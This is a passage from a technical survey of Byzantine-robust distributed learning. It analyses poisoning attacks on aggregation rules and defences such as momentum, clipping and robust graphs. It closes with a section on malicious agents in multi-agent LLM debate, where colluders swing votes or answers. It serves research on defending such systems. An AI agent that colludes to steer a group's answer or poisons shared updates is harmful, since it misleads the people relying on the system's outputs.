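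$$\mu\,(w_k-1) = 0.30\,\mu\sigma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w_k-1 = 0.30\,\sigma = 0.06 .$$

The final displacement is ten times the push from a single round. The step size cancels out, so smaller steps don't reduce the displacement. They do make a lone node more accurate, cutting its typical error from 0.045 with a step size of 0.1 to 0.014 with 0.01. In this network, one bad node in five is enough to make cooperation through a median worse than working alone. If $u$ were 0.1 instead of 1, the readings would pull back more weakly and the displacement would be 0.6.

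### The sensitivity curve

The statistician John Tukey proposed a way to plot how much a single input can move an estimate. Let $\mathcal Y$ be the $N-1$ honest messages and $z$ an added one. The sensitivity curve is

$$\mathrm{SC}(z) = N\,\big[\mathrm{agg}(\mathcal Y\cup\{z\})-\mathrm{agg}(\mathcal Y)\big] .$$

When several nodes collude, $z$ becomes a group of identical messages. The table shows the curve for the running example, where the honest messages are 0.97, 0.98, 1.02 and 1.05. Dividing the curve's values by five gives the actual shift.

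| Added message | Mean | Median | M-estimator, Tukey's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 11 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The curve's maximum height is the largest influence a message can have. It is unlimited for the mean, 0.10 for the median and about 0.11 for the M-estimator. A message of 11 has no effect on the M-estimator, but one near 1.15 moves it slightly further than any message can move the median.

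Between 0.98 and 1.02, the median equals the added message, so a small change in that message moves the median by the same amount and the mean by a fifth as much. One message can move the result much further when the honest values are spread out. For inputs of length at most $C$, *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) finds arrangements in which replacing one honest input moves Krum or either median by $2C$, the largest distance possible.

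The rejection point is where the curve falls to zero and stays there. It is about 1.3 for the M-estimator, but the median and the mean have no rejection point.

Schroth and colleagues note that reducing the worst influence neighbours can have also makes a rule less efficient, meaning that it averages out noise from honest nodes less well. A node can eliminate that influence only by ignoring its neighbours.

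### Aiming for the peak and keeping the direction

Statisticians use the sensitivity curve to choose rules that tolerate accidental errors, but an attacker can also use its peak to find the most harmful message. In *Attacks on Robust Distributed Learning Schemes via Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2023) had every Byzantine neighbour send the smallest value at which the curve peaks, chosen separately for each unknown.

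Their 2024 paper adds a condition on direction. Under many rules, several different messages are equally influential. An M-estimator applied separately to each of ten unknowns has two such peaks per unknown, which makes 1,024 equally harmful combinations. If an attacker switches between them at random, its pushes partly cancel. With $u=1$ and a step size of 0.05, repeated pushes of size $b$ in one direction produce a steady displacement of $20b$. Pushes in random directions typically produce about $3b$, and pushes that alternate between two opposite directions produce about $0.5b$. The attacker therefore chooses the most influential message among those that push in nearly the same direction as in the previous round.

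A different sequence of messages could do more harm than the one Schroth and colleagues call optimal, because their derivation covers only two consecutive rounds, assumes very small steps and maximises an upper bound on the damage.

### Two earlier attacks

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) had already shown that colluders can do damage without leaving the range of honest values. The colluders all send the same value, a moderate distance from the honest average. By chance, a few honest values lie further out on that side, which puts the colluders' value at or near the median. A rule that discards outliers then keeps the false value. The colluders don't need to see anyone else's data, since they can estimate the honest average and spread from their own.

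In one test, a server trained a network to classify small colour photographs, and a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. The attack reduced it by 28% under plain averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan (which combines Krum with a trimmed mean) and 66% under Krum. Plain averaging did best because it reduces the shift to a fifth of its size, while Krum selects a single worker's message and can pass on the whole shift. Plain averaging is still unsafe, because one worker can ruin it by sending a huge value.

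*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack that makes the combined gradient point the wrong way. This can happen even when a robust rule guarantees that the combined gradient is within some distance of the honest average. Suppose three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with an average of 0.1, and two colluders send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server steps in the wrong direction. The attack becomes easier as training nears the solution, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise remains. The five-node example stops drifting where the gradient and the noise balance. The paper's theorem about the median assumes the smallest possible honest majority, and its experiment had 12 bad workers out of 25, so both are close to worst cases.

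In both attacks, the bad workers send an estimate of the honest average plus a scaled shift (*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, 2021). In "A Little Is Enough", the shift is based on the spread of the honest gradients, and in inner-product manipulation it points in the opposite direction to their average. Schroth and colleagues interpret "A Little Is Enough" as searching for a high point on the sensitivity curve, using the normal distribution in place of the curve.

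The "A Little Is Enough" attack also keeps nearly the same direction from round to round, although it wasn't designed to. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) measured a cosine similarity of 0.94 between its shifts in consecutive rounds, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The similarity is high because the spread of honest gradients changes slowly during training. When they reversed the shift in every second round without changing its size, a model that used a trimmed mean trained normally, so the harm came mainly from shifts accumulating over many rounds.

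### Simulated attacks on a diffusion network

Schroth and colleagues tested their aligned attack on the same 30-node network they had used to compare the mean with the medians. Every neighbourhood had an honest majority. The nodes worked on the same linear and digit problems, and the linear problem had a noise variance of 0.01 and a step size of 0.05.

One of the rules they attacked was IOS, which repeatedly discards the message furthest from the average until it has removed as many messages as there are Byzantine neighbours. They gave IOS the true number of these neighbours. Another was a Huber-type M-estimator, whose weights fall with distance but never reach zero. In the linear problem, very large values and "A Little Is Enough" had little effect on either rule, while the aligned attack raised the error much more. The aligned attack also did the most damage in the digit problem, where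 it reduced the Huber-type rule's accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing randomly among ten digits.

They also attacked the median with very large values, varying only their direction. Random directions did the least harm. Values pointing opposite to the honest update slowed learning, and stopped it when there were more Byzantine nodes.

In the 2023 simulations, with 32 nodes, every rule diverged under at least one attack. Some of these failures have a simpler explanation than accumulated distortions. The trimmed mean again used the 7% setting, which discards one value at each end in a typical neighbourhood of 22, so it could not tolerate two Byzantine neighbours.

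In self-centred clipping, a node pulls distant messages towards its own estimate before averaging. Schroth and colleagues could not find an optimal attack on this rule. The most influential message changes direction at random from round to round, so an attacker must give up some influence or some alignment. They leave open which compromise is best. Simpler attacks still affected the rule, especially when nodes recalculated the clipping distance every round.

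### Is absolute robustness impossible?

Schroth and colleagues conclude that an absolutely robust rule seems "very difficult, if not impossible", because attackers can affect any rule that uses neighbours' information. If "absolutely robust" means that a bad neighbour has no influence, their conclusion is true almost by definition.

Theorems about robust aggregation guarantee only that the error is limited, since the lower bound on the robustness coefficient makes some error unavoidable even in a single round. A simulation in which an attack raises the error therefore contradicts these theorems only if the error exceeds the guaranteed limit. Comparing the error with that of a node working alone is more useful, and the median failed that comparison in the five-node example.

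Accumulation over many rounds is a separate problem, but it isn't inevitable for every method. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a lasting error is unavoidable for methods that would give the same result if someone shuffled the senders' names in every round. Such a method can't connect a small distortion in one round with the same sender's distortion in the next. For a strongly convex loss, the excess loss is at least of the order of $\delta s^2/m$, where $\delta$ is the share of bad workers, $s^2$ the variance of the gradient noise and $m$ the curvature. The result applies to all the usual medians and trimmed means, but not to methods that track each sender over time.

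### Momentum and centred clipping

The memory can be very simple. Each worker sends a moving average of its gradients, called momentum, instead of its latest gradient $g$:

$$m_{k,i} = (1-\beta)\,g_{k,i} + \beta\,m_{k,i-1} .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this is equivalent to averaging 19 independent readings. The noise in honest messages mostly cancels, so those messages move closer together. A push that always has the same direction doesn't cancel, so an attacker must make it smaller or stand out. In the five-node example, if the nodes took the median of such averages, the final displacement would fall from 0.06 to 0.014. With $\beta = 0.99$ it would be 0.004, but the nodes would respond more slowly to a moving target.

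Karimireddy and colleagues combine momentum with centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each message can pull it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_k (m_k-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\lVert m_k-v\rVert}\Big) .$$

No single message can move the result by more than $\tau/n$. They prove that with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared gradient falls towards zero as training goes on, at a rate of the order of

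$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)}$$

after $T$ rounds. Ignoring constants, 25 workers with a tenth of them bad would have 0.37 times the bound of a lone worker, compared with 0.2 times if all were honest. The constants are not small, however. The one in the proof for centred clipping is 4,000, and that proof allows at most 10% bad workers.

In experiments with 25 workers, momentum generally helped every aggregation rule. Centred clipping with momentum came very close to attack-free accuracy against both "A Little Is Enough" with five bad workers and inner-product manipulation with 11 bad workers.

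This answers the impossibility claim, but only under conditions that a diffusion network may not meet. The honest workers must draw data from the same distribution, a server must combine the messages, the step size must be smaller for longer planned training runs, and the same workers must be bad throughout. If different workers could turn bad in each round, the lower bound would apply to every method, with or without memory.

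### Clipping attacked in turn

Özfatura and colleagues found a weakness in the choice of $v$. Earlier attacks placed their messages near the current honest average, but centred clipping measures distance from the previous result. Their attack places false messages close to the previous result, where clipping leaves them unchanged, and shifts them at right angles to the direction of learning. The shifts accumulate, and each one moves the centre for the next round. As with distance-based weights, the deceiver can influence the reference from which the defence measures error.

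The attack reduced test accuracy by up to 33% in image classification, and it also worked against the trimmed mean and the geometric median. Checking the angle between each message and the previous result wouldn't have helped. In one setting with $\beta=0.9$, the cosine similarity was 0.77 for the false messages and 0.2 for the honest average, so the honest workers looked more suspicious. Momentum also helped the attacker because it made the direction of learning steadier and easier to stay aligned with.

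One remedy is to process the workers in groups, using a new centre for each group that depends on the earlier groups. This makes it harder for an attacker to predict which centre the server will use for the attacker's message.

Consistency alone can also defeat defences that use memory. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) gave fake participants a random update direction that they kept throughout training, without knowing the honest data or the defence. The attack broke eight defences. One of these looks for participants whose updates are inconsistent over time, and it failed because the fake participants' updates were very consistent. A new detector that looked for a constant direction failed once the attackers reversed a small random part of that direction in each round.

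Later defences mostly limit how far an attacker can push the result in each round. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) gives strong limits on the error per round for models with many parameters, with computing time that grows only slightly faster than the size of the input. Its aggregator stopped many existing attacks and lost little accuracy when there was no attack. But *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) tests a different robust rule with values that are about as extreme as the rule will accept and all on the side set by the first gradient, which again combines high influence with a constant direction.

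Momentum remains the standard protection against the accumulation of small distortions. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik, 2026) combines it with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across directions. They tested five attacks on image classifiers and four on a language model with 38 million parameters, and their version did better under attack than ordinary gradient steps. In one control, the attacker could tune its messages by querying the geometric median a limited number of times, and the geometric median still did substantially better than averaging. Their theorem leaves an error that doesn't vanish when honest workers have different data.

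Results against one attack don't reliably predict results against another. In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026), a method with momentum reached 86% accuracy on handwritten digits under a bit-flipping attack, compared with 77–79% for the basic method. When the bad workers copied an honest one, all the methods did about equally well.

### Slow drift compared with capture

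An attack that captures distance-based weights also takes many rounds, but it moves the target only if the target ignores nearly everything else, because the deceiver's message is almost identical to the target's last estimate. Once the deceiver has nearly all the weight, nothing pulls the target back, and the deceiver can lead it to any value.

An attacker facing a median or an M-estimator can't get that much weight. It sends a message at or beyond the edge of the honest spread, which shifts the estimates slightly, and relies on the honest nodes to carry that shift into the next round. The honest nodes' readings pull the estimates back more strongly as the displacement grows. In the five-node example, the drift stops at 0.06, whereas a captured node could end up at 2, a displacement of 1. The drift reaches 90% of its final size after about 22 rounds with a step size of 0.1 and 230 with 0.01.

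More honest neighbours also reduce drift. With 19 honest nodes and one Byzantine node, all linked to one another, the median would settle only about 0.013 from the truth. But honest neighbours give a captured node almost no protection, however many there are, because distance-based weights disregard them. Drift also requires the attacker to push many honest nodes at once, since any it doesn't reach limit how far the others drift, whereas a capture needs only one target.

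## What the network and honest disagreement allow

More honest neighbours reduce a node's drift only if the node uses their information. A robust rule can prevent this, because a node that discards unusual messages also discards honest ones that differ from its own estimate.

### When trimming splits an honest network

The clearest case comes from consensus, in which nodes take no new readings and only average their starting values until they agree. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule for this problem called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). In each round, a node does the following:

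1. It sorts the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. Of the values above its own, it discards the $F$ largest, or all of them if there are fewer than $F$. It treats the values below its own in the same way.
3. It takes a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

Unlike a trimmed mean, which may discard the node's own value, W-MSR always keeps it. Under an F-local bound, every value that remains after step 2 lies within the range of the honest values, so the honest nodes' values always stay within their initial range.

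Nodes can stay in range without ever agreeing, even if none of them is Byzantine. For example, eight honest nodes might form two groups of four, with each node linked to the other three members of its group and to two members of the other group. One group starts at 0, the other starts at 1, and every node uses $F=2$. A node at 0 receives three zeros and two ones, discards both ones and stays at 0. A node at 1 likewise discards the two zeros it receives, so no node ever changes its value.

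This network is well connected by the usual measure, since at least five nodes must be removed to disconnect it. LeBlanc and colleagues recall that a connectivity of $2F+1$, which is five here, is enough to defeat $F$ bad nodes if honest nodes know the layout of the network and relay messages along several routes. A node running W-MSR knows only its neighbours' values, so connectivity doesn't show whether the algorithm can withstand $F$ bad nodes.

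### Robust graphs

They replace it with $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for every two non-empty groups of nodes that share no members, at least one group has a member with $r$ or more neighbours outside that group.

The eight-node network isn't 3-robust, because each node in the two groups of four has only two neighbours outside its group. A network of five nodes that are all linked to one another is 3-robust, even though each node has four neighbours, one fewer than in the eight-node network, which stalls. Of any two non-overlapping groups of these five nodes, the smaller has at most two members, and each member has at least three neighbours outside the group.

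The proof that robustness is enough tracks two groups, the honest nodes with the highest values and those with the lowest. If the groups share no nodes, some honest node in one of them has more than $F$ honest neighbours outside its group. It can discard at most $F$ of these neighbours' values, so it keeps at least one, which moves its own value towards those outside the group. Repeating the argument empties one of the groups, and the range of honest values shrinks to zero. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) similarly describes robustness as a guarantee that new information enters at least one of any two groups.

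LeBlanc and colleagues show that, for Byzantine nodes under an F-local bound, W-MSR always brings the honest nodes to agreement if and only if the network of honest nodes alone is $(F+1)$-robust. A designer doesn't know in advance which nodes will be Byzantine, but it is always sufficient for the whole network to be $(2F+1)$-robust. The five fully linked nodes can therefore tolerate one Byzantine node. Every node in a $(2F+1)$-robust network needs at least $2F+1$ neighbours, but the eight-node example shows that this many neighbours doesn't guarantee robustness.

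Checking whether a given network is robust is hard. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes that the problem is coNP-complete for the more general form of robustness, so no known method solves it quickly for every large network. Building a robust network is much easier, because a small $r$-robust network stays $r$-robust as it grows if each new node is linked to at least $r$ existing nodes. Removing up to $k$ incoming links from every node then lowers the robustness by at most $k$.

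In a simulation with 14 nodes, LeBlanc and colleagues made the node with the most links malicious. Under ordinary averaging, it pulled the other nodes outside their starting range of 0 to 1. Under W-MSR, the honest nodes agreed on a value inside that range, but the malicious node could still have set that value by starting at it and never changing. W-MSR therefore protects agreement much better than it protects accuracy. Diffusion nodes have a further safeguard, because their readings would pull two stalled groups towards the same true value. Such a stalemate is a danger mainly when the groups' data favour different values.

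### Clipping and the thin bridge

A node can shorten the pull of a distant message instead of discarding the message. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, analyse the rule that an earlier version of their paper called self-centred clipping:

$$w_k = \psi_k + \sum_{\ell\neq k} a_{\ell k}\,(\psi_\ell-\psi_k)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau_k}{\lVert\psi_\ell-\psi_k\rVert}\Big) .$$

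Each neighbour can pull the node by at most its weight times $\tau_k$. In the running example, with uniform weights and $\tau_k=0.05$, the node treats a message of 11 as 1.07 and arrives at 1.018. A message of 1,000 gives the same result. The two stalled groups would also start to move, because each node at 0 would take a small step towards its two neighbours at 1.

Two quantities decide whether clipping brings honest nodes together. One is $\delta$, the largest total weight that any honest node gives to its Byzantine neighbours. The other is the spectral gap $\gamma$ of the honest network, which measures how well it mixes: one round of plain averaging among honest nodes shrinks their disagreement by at least the fraction $\gamma$. The gap is 1 if all honest nodes have links to one another with equal weights, and 0 if the honest network is in separate pieces. With a suitable $\tau_k$, one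 round of ClippedGossip multiplies the disagreement by at most

$$1-\gamma+c\sqrt{\delta} ,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The guarantee therefore requires $\gamma > c\sqrt\delta$, or $\delta<\gamma^2/c^2$. The share of Byzantine nodes in the whole network doesn't appear. One Byzantine node with heavy links to everybody can do more harm than a large number at the edges.

Because of the square, poor mixing makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose a single bridge connects two groups of ten honest nodes, each group fully connected, and a Byzantine node is linked to both ends of the bridge. With Metropolis weights, $\gamma$ is below 0.017 and $\sqrt\delta$ is 0.29, so the condition would hold only if $c$ were below about 0.06.

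He and colleagues prove that no better rule can work on such a network in general. Call the groups A and B, and suppose the goal is to compute the average of all honest nodes' starting values. Every node in A starts at 0. The Byzantine node acts as if it were the link to another group just like B.

| | Group B starts at | The invented group starts at | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
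| Case 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Group A receives the same information in both cases, one group at 0 and one at 1, so its estimate must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. A single Byzantine node with two links is enough to cause this error, however large the groups are.

This argument depends on B having information that A can't get anywhere else. If both groups measured the same unknown, A could use only its own readings and would lose just the noise reduction that B provides. For two groups of equal size with equally good sensors, that loss would double A's mean-square deviation (MSD).

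### Later limits for gossip

The theorem requires a suitable $\tau_k$, but Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* that a node could compute it only if it knew which neighbours were honest. In their experiments, He et al. used a rule of thumb instead, which their theory doesn't cover.

Gaucher and colleagues' unified breakdown analysis gives a threshold that a node can compute. If $b$ is the assumed limit on Byzantine neighbours and all links count equally, the node sets $\tau_k$ to the distance of its $2b$-th furthest neighbour. For $b=1$ in the running example, that is the second-largest distance, which is 0.05. For the node that a deceiver has already led to an estimate of 1.50, the same rule gives 0.47. The combined estimate is then 1.19, while a fixed threshold of 0.05 would have left it at 1.43.

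The guarantee for this rule requires $4b<\mu$, where $\mu$ is the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, a quantity closely related to the spectral gap. Provably, no algorithm can have a guarantee stated in these terms once $2b\ge\mu$. In a fully linked network, $\mu$ equals the number of honest nodes, so the rule tolerates just under one fifth Byzantine nodes, compared with the theoretical limit of one third. An earlier method tolerated a Byzantine fraction of only about $1/(9\sqrt{H})$ with $H$ honest nodes, or about 1% when $H=100$.

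In the network with the single bridge, $\mu$ is at most 0.2, so even one Byzantine neighbour rules out any such guarantee. Adding honest links inside each group wouldn't help, because the limit doesn't depend on how many honest neighbours a node has. A particular network may still tolerate more Byzantine neighbours than the formula allows, since the impossibility result only shows that each algorithm fails on some network with the same $\mu$ and $b$.

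Attackers can also look for the bridge. Gaucher and colleagues designed an attack that finds the weakest cut in the honest network and pushes the nodes on either side of it in opposite directions. It aims to create disagreement over a longer period than an earlier attack, which maximised disagreement only in the next round.

When the condition holds, a single round of the rule always reduces the total error. But bias builds up over repeated rounds and can outweigh their benefit. In a poorly connected network, many rounds can leave the nodes in close agreement but with a larger total error, relative to the original average, than they started with.

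*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) considers corrupted nodes that start from false rankings but then average correctly. Such nodes can shift the final consensus under any network layout, because averaging spreads false starting values just as it spreads true ones. An honest node's resilience improves exponentially with the number of rounds, presumably because it receives information from more honest nodes.

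### When the outlier is honest

When honest nodes hold different data, an unusual message doesn't necessarily come from a Byzantine node. The lower bound on the robustness coefficient is based on this ambiguity, and it implies an unavoidable error proportional to how far apart the honest values are.

More readings don't help here. They make each node surer of the value its own data favour, but those values stay apart. Robust methods therefore leave a bias that grows with the honest nodes' disagreement. Write $\zeta^2$ for the average squared distance between honest nodes' gradients and their mean. He and colleagues show that training with ClippedGossip and momentum ends up with a squared gradient of the order of

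$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\gamma^2} ,$$

so poor mixing and disagreement multiply each other's effect. Doubling the disagreement $\zeta$ quadruples this term, and so does halving the gap $\gamma$. Gaucher and colleagues find that several rounds of communication between corrections reduce the dependence on the gap from $1/\gamma^2$ to $1/\gamma$, at the price of more messages.

Diffusion LMS with a single target partly avoids this problem. Nodes may have very different rows $u$, but every honest node's expected correction is zero at the true value, so their expected gradients agree there. The bias matters when nodes have different targets, or when they train a classifier and each node has seen only some of the categories.

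### Wrong labels and the plain mean

Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, explain why plain averaging can beat robust aggregation when only labels are wrong and honest workers' data differ greatly from one another. They study a central server with some poisoned workers. Let $\delta$ now be the share of poisoned workers, $\xi$ the largest distance of an honest worker's gradient from the honest average, and $A$ the largest distance for a poisoned worker.

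The plain mean is easy to analyse. It equals $1-\delta$ times the honest average plus $\delta$ times the poisoned one, so it is off by at most $\delta A$, and the squared error is at most $\delta^2A^2$. No method that lacks knowledge of which workers are honest can guarantee an order smaller than

$$\delta^2\min(A^2,\xi^2) .$$

The mean matches this bound whenever $A$ is no larger than $\xi$, up to a constant. This condition can't be guaranteed against Byzantine workers, because their $A$ has no limit. A wrong label, however, has a limited effect on the gradient. In softmax regression, a standard classification method, a sample's gradient consists of its features multiplied by numbers between −1 and 1, one for each class. Changing the label changes only those numbers.

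The robust rules pay for protection against much larger disturbances. If $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ and that of centred clipping is $\delta\xi^2$. Relative to the mean, and ignoring constants, these bounds are larger by the following factors:

| Share of poisoned workers | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping |
|---|---|---|
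| 10% | 1.6 | 10 |
| 30% | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 45% | 100 | 2.2 |

These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that the mean does better in practice. Peng and colleagues therefore ran experiments with ten workers, one of them poisoned, and three ways of dividing the data. When each worker had a random share of the handwritten digits, the mean was clearly the least accurate rule in softmax regression. With moderately different shares, two methods that filter out suspicious gradients did best. When each worker had images of only one digit, every rule lost accuracy to the attack, but the mean lost the least. The same held for small neural networks on colour photographs, where the trimmed mean failed altogether.

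The last division of the data explains the reversal. A worker that holds all the sevens sends gradients unlike any other worker's, so a rule that discards outliers also discards most of the information about sevens available to the server.

In the 2026 extension to networks by Peng and colleagues, connectivity matters again. A robust rule depends on the share of poisoned nodes within a neighbourhood, which can be far higher than the share in the whole network. Suppose one node in ten is poisoned, and an honest node has two neighbours, one of them poisoned. Counting the node itself, a third of its neighbourhood is poisoned. For a poisoned share $\delta$, the trimmed mean's error relative to the honest spread is of the order of $\delta/(1-2\delta)$. This factor is 1 when $\delta$ is a third, but the convergence theorem requires it to be below a quarter.

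With Metropolis weights, in contrast, every node has the same long-run influence, so the poisoned node's share stays at 10% wherever it sits. The poisoned node also passes on honest information correctly, so the plain mean can work even if honest nodes can reach one another only through a poisoned one, which would be impossible with a Byzantine node in that position.

### Sensors to spare

Honest nodes may also disagree because each measures only part of the unknown quantity. A node then can't fully check a neighbour's estimate against its own data, so protection against Byzantine nodes has to come from having more sensors than the task needs.

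Suppose sensor $j$ measures $a_j\cdot w$, where the row $a_j$ is known and fixed. If there are no bad sensors, recovering $w$ requires the rows together to have rank $M$, the number of unknowns. For a state that changes over time, Doostmohammadian and colleagues give a corresponding rank test that also counts the information from successive readings.

With up to $m$ bad sensors, the unknown must stay recoverable after the removal of any $2m$ sensors. Otherwise, for some set of $2m$ sensors, two different values $w$ and $w'$ would produce the same measurements at all the other sensors. If half of that set reported what it would measure under $w$ and the other half what it would measure under $w'$, either half could be the bad one, and no one could tell from the data whether the true value was $w$ or $w'$.

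The condition is also sufficient if there is no noise. If a candidate value agrees with the reports of all but $m$ of the $N$ sensors, at most $m$ of the sensors it agrees with are bad, so it matches the true value on at least $N-2m$ honest sensors. Those are enough to determine the unknown, so the candidate is the true value.

The number of sensors needed depends on what they measure. Locating a target in the plane when one sensor is bad takes six sensors if they measure only east–west or north–south position, three of each. Four are enough if each measures along a different direction, because any two of them fix the target's position.

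Searching through all subsets of sensors is slow and copes badly with noise. Chen, Kar and Moura instead limit how hard any reading can pull. In their saturating-gain estimator, each node averages its own readings over time, computes the difference $e$ between that average and the value its estimate predicts, and multiplies its correction by

$$\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau_i}{|e|}\Big) .$$

Each node also moves towards its neighbours' estimates in the ordinary way. If a sensor is stuck at 11 while the estimate is 1, and the step size is 0.1, a limit $\tau_i$ of 0.5 on the difference reduces the correction from 1 to 0.05. The limit shrinks over time, which is possible because the honest nodes' averaged readings become more accurate. The limit bounds a bad sensor's influence, so the honest sensors can outweigh it if enough of them measure the same part of the unknown. Guo and Zhang list innovation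 saturation, the general name for this technique, among the available defences.

The estimator tolerates the same number of altered sensors in any connected network. The results on W-MSR and gossip seem to contradict this only because they concern a different attack. A node with an altered sensor still averages correctly and passes on good information, but the rule does not limit a node that sends false estimates.

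In Guo and Zhang's algorithm, diffusion nodes pool partial information. Each node sends its estimate together with a matrix that records how much information its data contain in each direction, and the combine step weights estimates by those matrices. A node with data only on east–west position therefore has little influence on the north–south estimate. Guo and Zhang prove that all nodes find the true value if their data jointly contain enough information, even if no node could find it alone. In their simulation, nodes working alone didn't converge. The proof covers only random impairment, though. A Byzantine node could falsely report precise information in every direction and so gain influence over every part of its neighbors' estimates.

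### Exact answers despite bad nodes

Two papers from April 2026 prove that the error can vanish. Each adds an assumption that lets the method distinguish a lie from an honest difference, so the results don't contradict the lower bounds.

Zhang and colleagues assume that all honest data come from a single distribution. This rules out real disagreement, so a neighbour whose gradients differ too much must be bad. Each node tests its neighbours once and then cuts links. It sets aside some data for the test, splits them in half, and chooses the cut-off to control the expected share of honest neighbours among those it cuts. Each cut is one-way, so a node may ignore a neighbour that still uses information from it. This creates unequal influence, which the algorithm corrects by rescaling the later steps.

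With $H$ honest nodes and $K$ rounds, the convergence rate is on the order of $1/\sqrt{HK}$. By this bound, 25 honest nodes need about a twenty-fifth of the rounds one node would need alone. The proof requires fewer than half of all nodes to be bad and the honest ones to form a connected network.

*Tight Convergence Rates for Online Distributed Linear Estimation with Adversarial Measurements* (Roy, Halder and colleagues, 2026) allows honest workers to measure entirely different things, but assumes that a central server knows each worker's row $a_j$. Ordinary robust aggregation can fail in this setting even if every worker is honest. If nine workers measure three coordinates, with three workers for each, then six of the nine gradients are always zero in any one coordinate. The median of all nine is therefore zero, and the estimate never moves.

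Their server keeps a running average $\bar y_j$ of each worker's reports and updates its estimate by

$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,a_j\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar y_j - a_j\cdot x) .$$

Only the sign of the difference counts, so a wildly false report has no more effect than a slightly false one. The server in effect minimises the sum of absolute errors, as a median does for a single unknown. With the nine workers, two honest ones outvote one dishonest one in each coordinate.

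The method needs a stronger form of redundancy. For every set $S$ of $m$ workers and every non-zero $x$,

$$\sum_{j\notin S}|a_j\cdot x| > \sum_{j\in S}|a_j\cdot x| .$$

No $m$ sensors may account for half or more of the total response to any change in the unknown. This implies the removal condition, that the remaining sensors can still detect every change after any $2m$ are removed. If only $2m$ sensors could detect some change $x$, each half of them would have to account for less than half of the total response, which is impossible. The converse is false. Four equally sensitive sensors spaced 45 degrees apart satisfy both conditions for one bad sensor, but if one sensor's row were ten times as long as the others, only the removal condition would hold.

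Roy and colleagues prove that the expected error after $n$ rounds is of order $1/\sqrt n$, with an extra factor of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ for one choice of step sizes. No method of this type has a better order, even when all workers are honest. Bad workers affect the constant factor. For the four equally sensitive sensors, one bad sensor multiplies the part of the bound that depends on the starting error by about 5.8. The rate also holds if only one randomly chosen worker reports at a time.

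The honest reports must be independent over time with bounded variance, the server must know a bounded region that contains the unknown, and the set of bad workers must not change. If the redundancy condition fails, the server may still recover exactly those components of the unknown that enough honest workers measure.

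## Language-model agents that exchange answers

Language-model agents can also form networks. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over a few rounds, and then choose a final answer by vote or another rule. These rounds resemble the adapt and combine steps of diffusion, and several research groups have borrowed medians, trimming and reputation from the literature on Byzantine nodes. But the earlier results rely on five assumptions that each fit poorly when agents exchange text: messages are points in a space with a meaningful average, honest nodes have a private check on the truth, the number of bad nodes is limited, honest errors are independent, and a message has influence only through its weight.

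### Answers that have no average

Unlike the average of two estimates, the average of two answers may be meaningless. In *MiniRep*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe ten agents that have to find the centre of the circle $x^2-6x+y^2+2y=9$. Seven correctly answer $(3,-1)$ and three malicious ones answer $(3,1)$. The average is $(3,-0.4)$, a wrong answer that no agent proposed.

A majority vote gives the right answer here, but it limits a minority's influence differently than a median does. The three colluders have no effect while the honest agents agree. If the honest votes split three, two and two, the colluders can make either of the smaller groups win by voting with it.

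Some systems convert answers into vectors before combining them. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) represents each answer's meaning as a vector, takes a weighted average of the vectors, and returns the answer whose vector is closest to the average. However, two solutions that differ by one minus sign could have almost the same vector.

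Even when language-model agents exchange plain numbers, they don't reliably agree on one. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent a starting value between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of those values. Every agent saw everyone's proposal and a short justification. Without any Byzantine agents, nodes that adopted the largest starting value would finish in one round, but the language-model agents succeeded within 50 rounds in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate was 67.4% for a model with 14 billion parameters and 15.8% for one with 8 billion. Telling the larger model's agents that Byzantine agents might be present cut their rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

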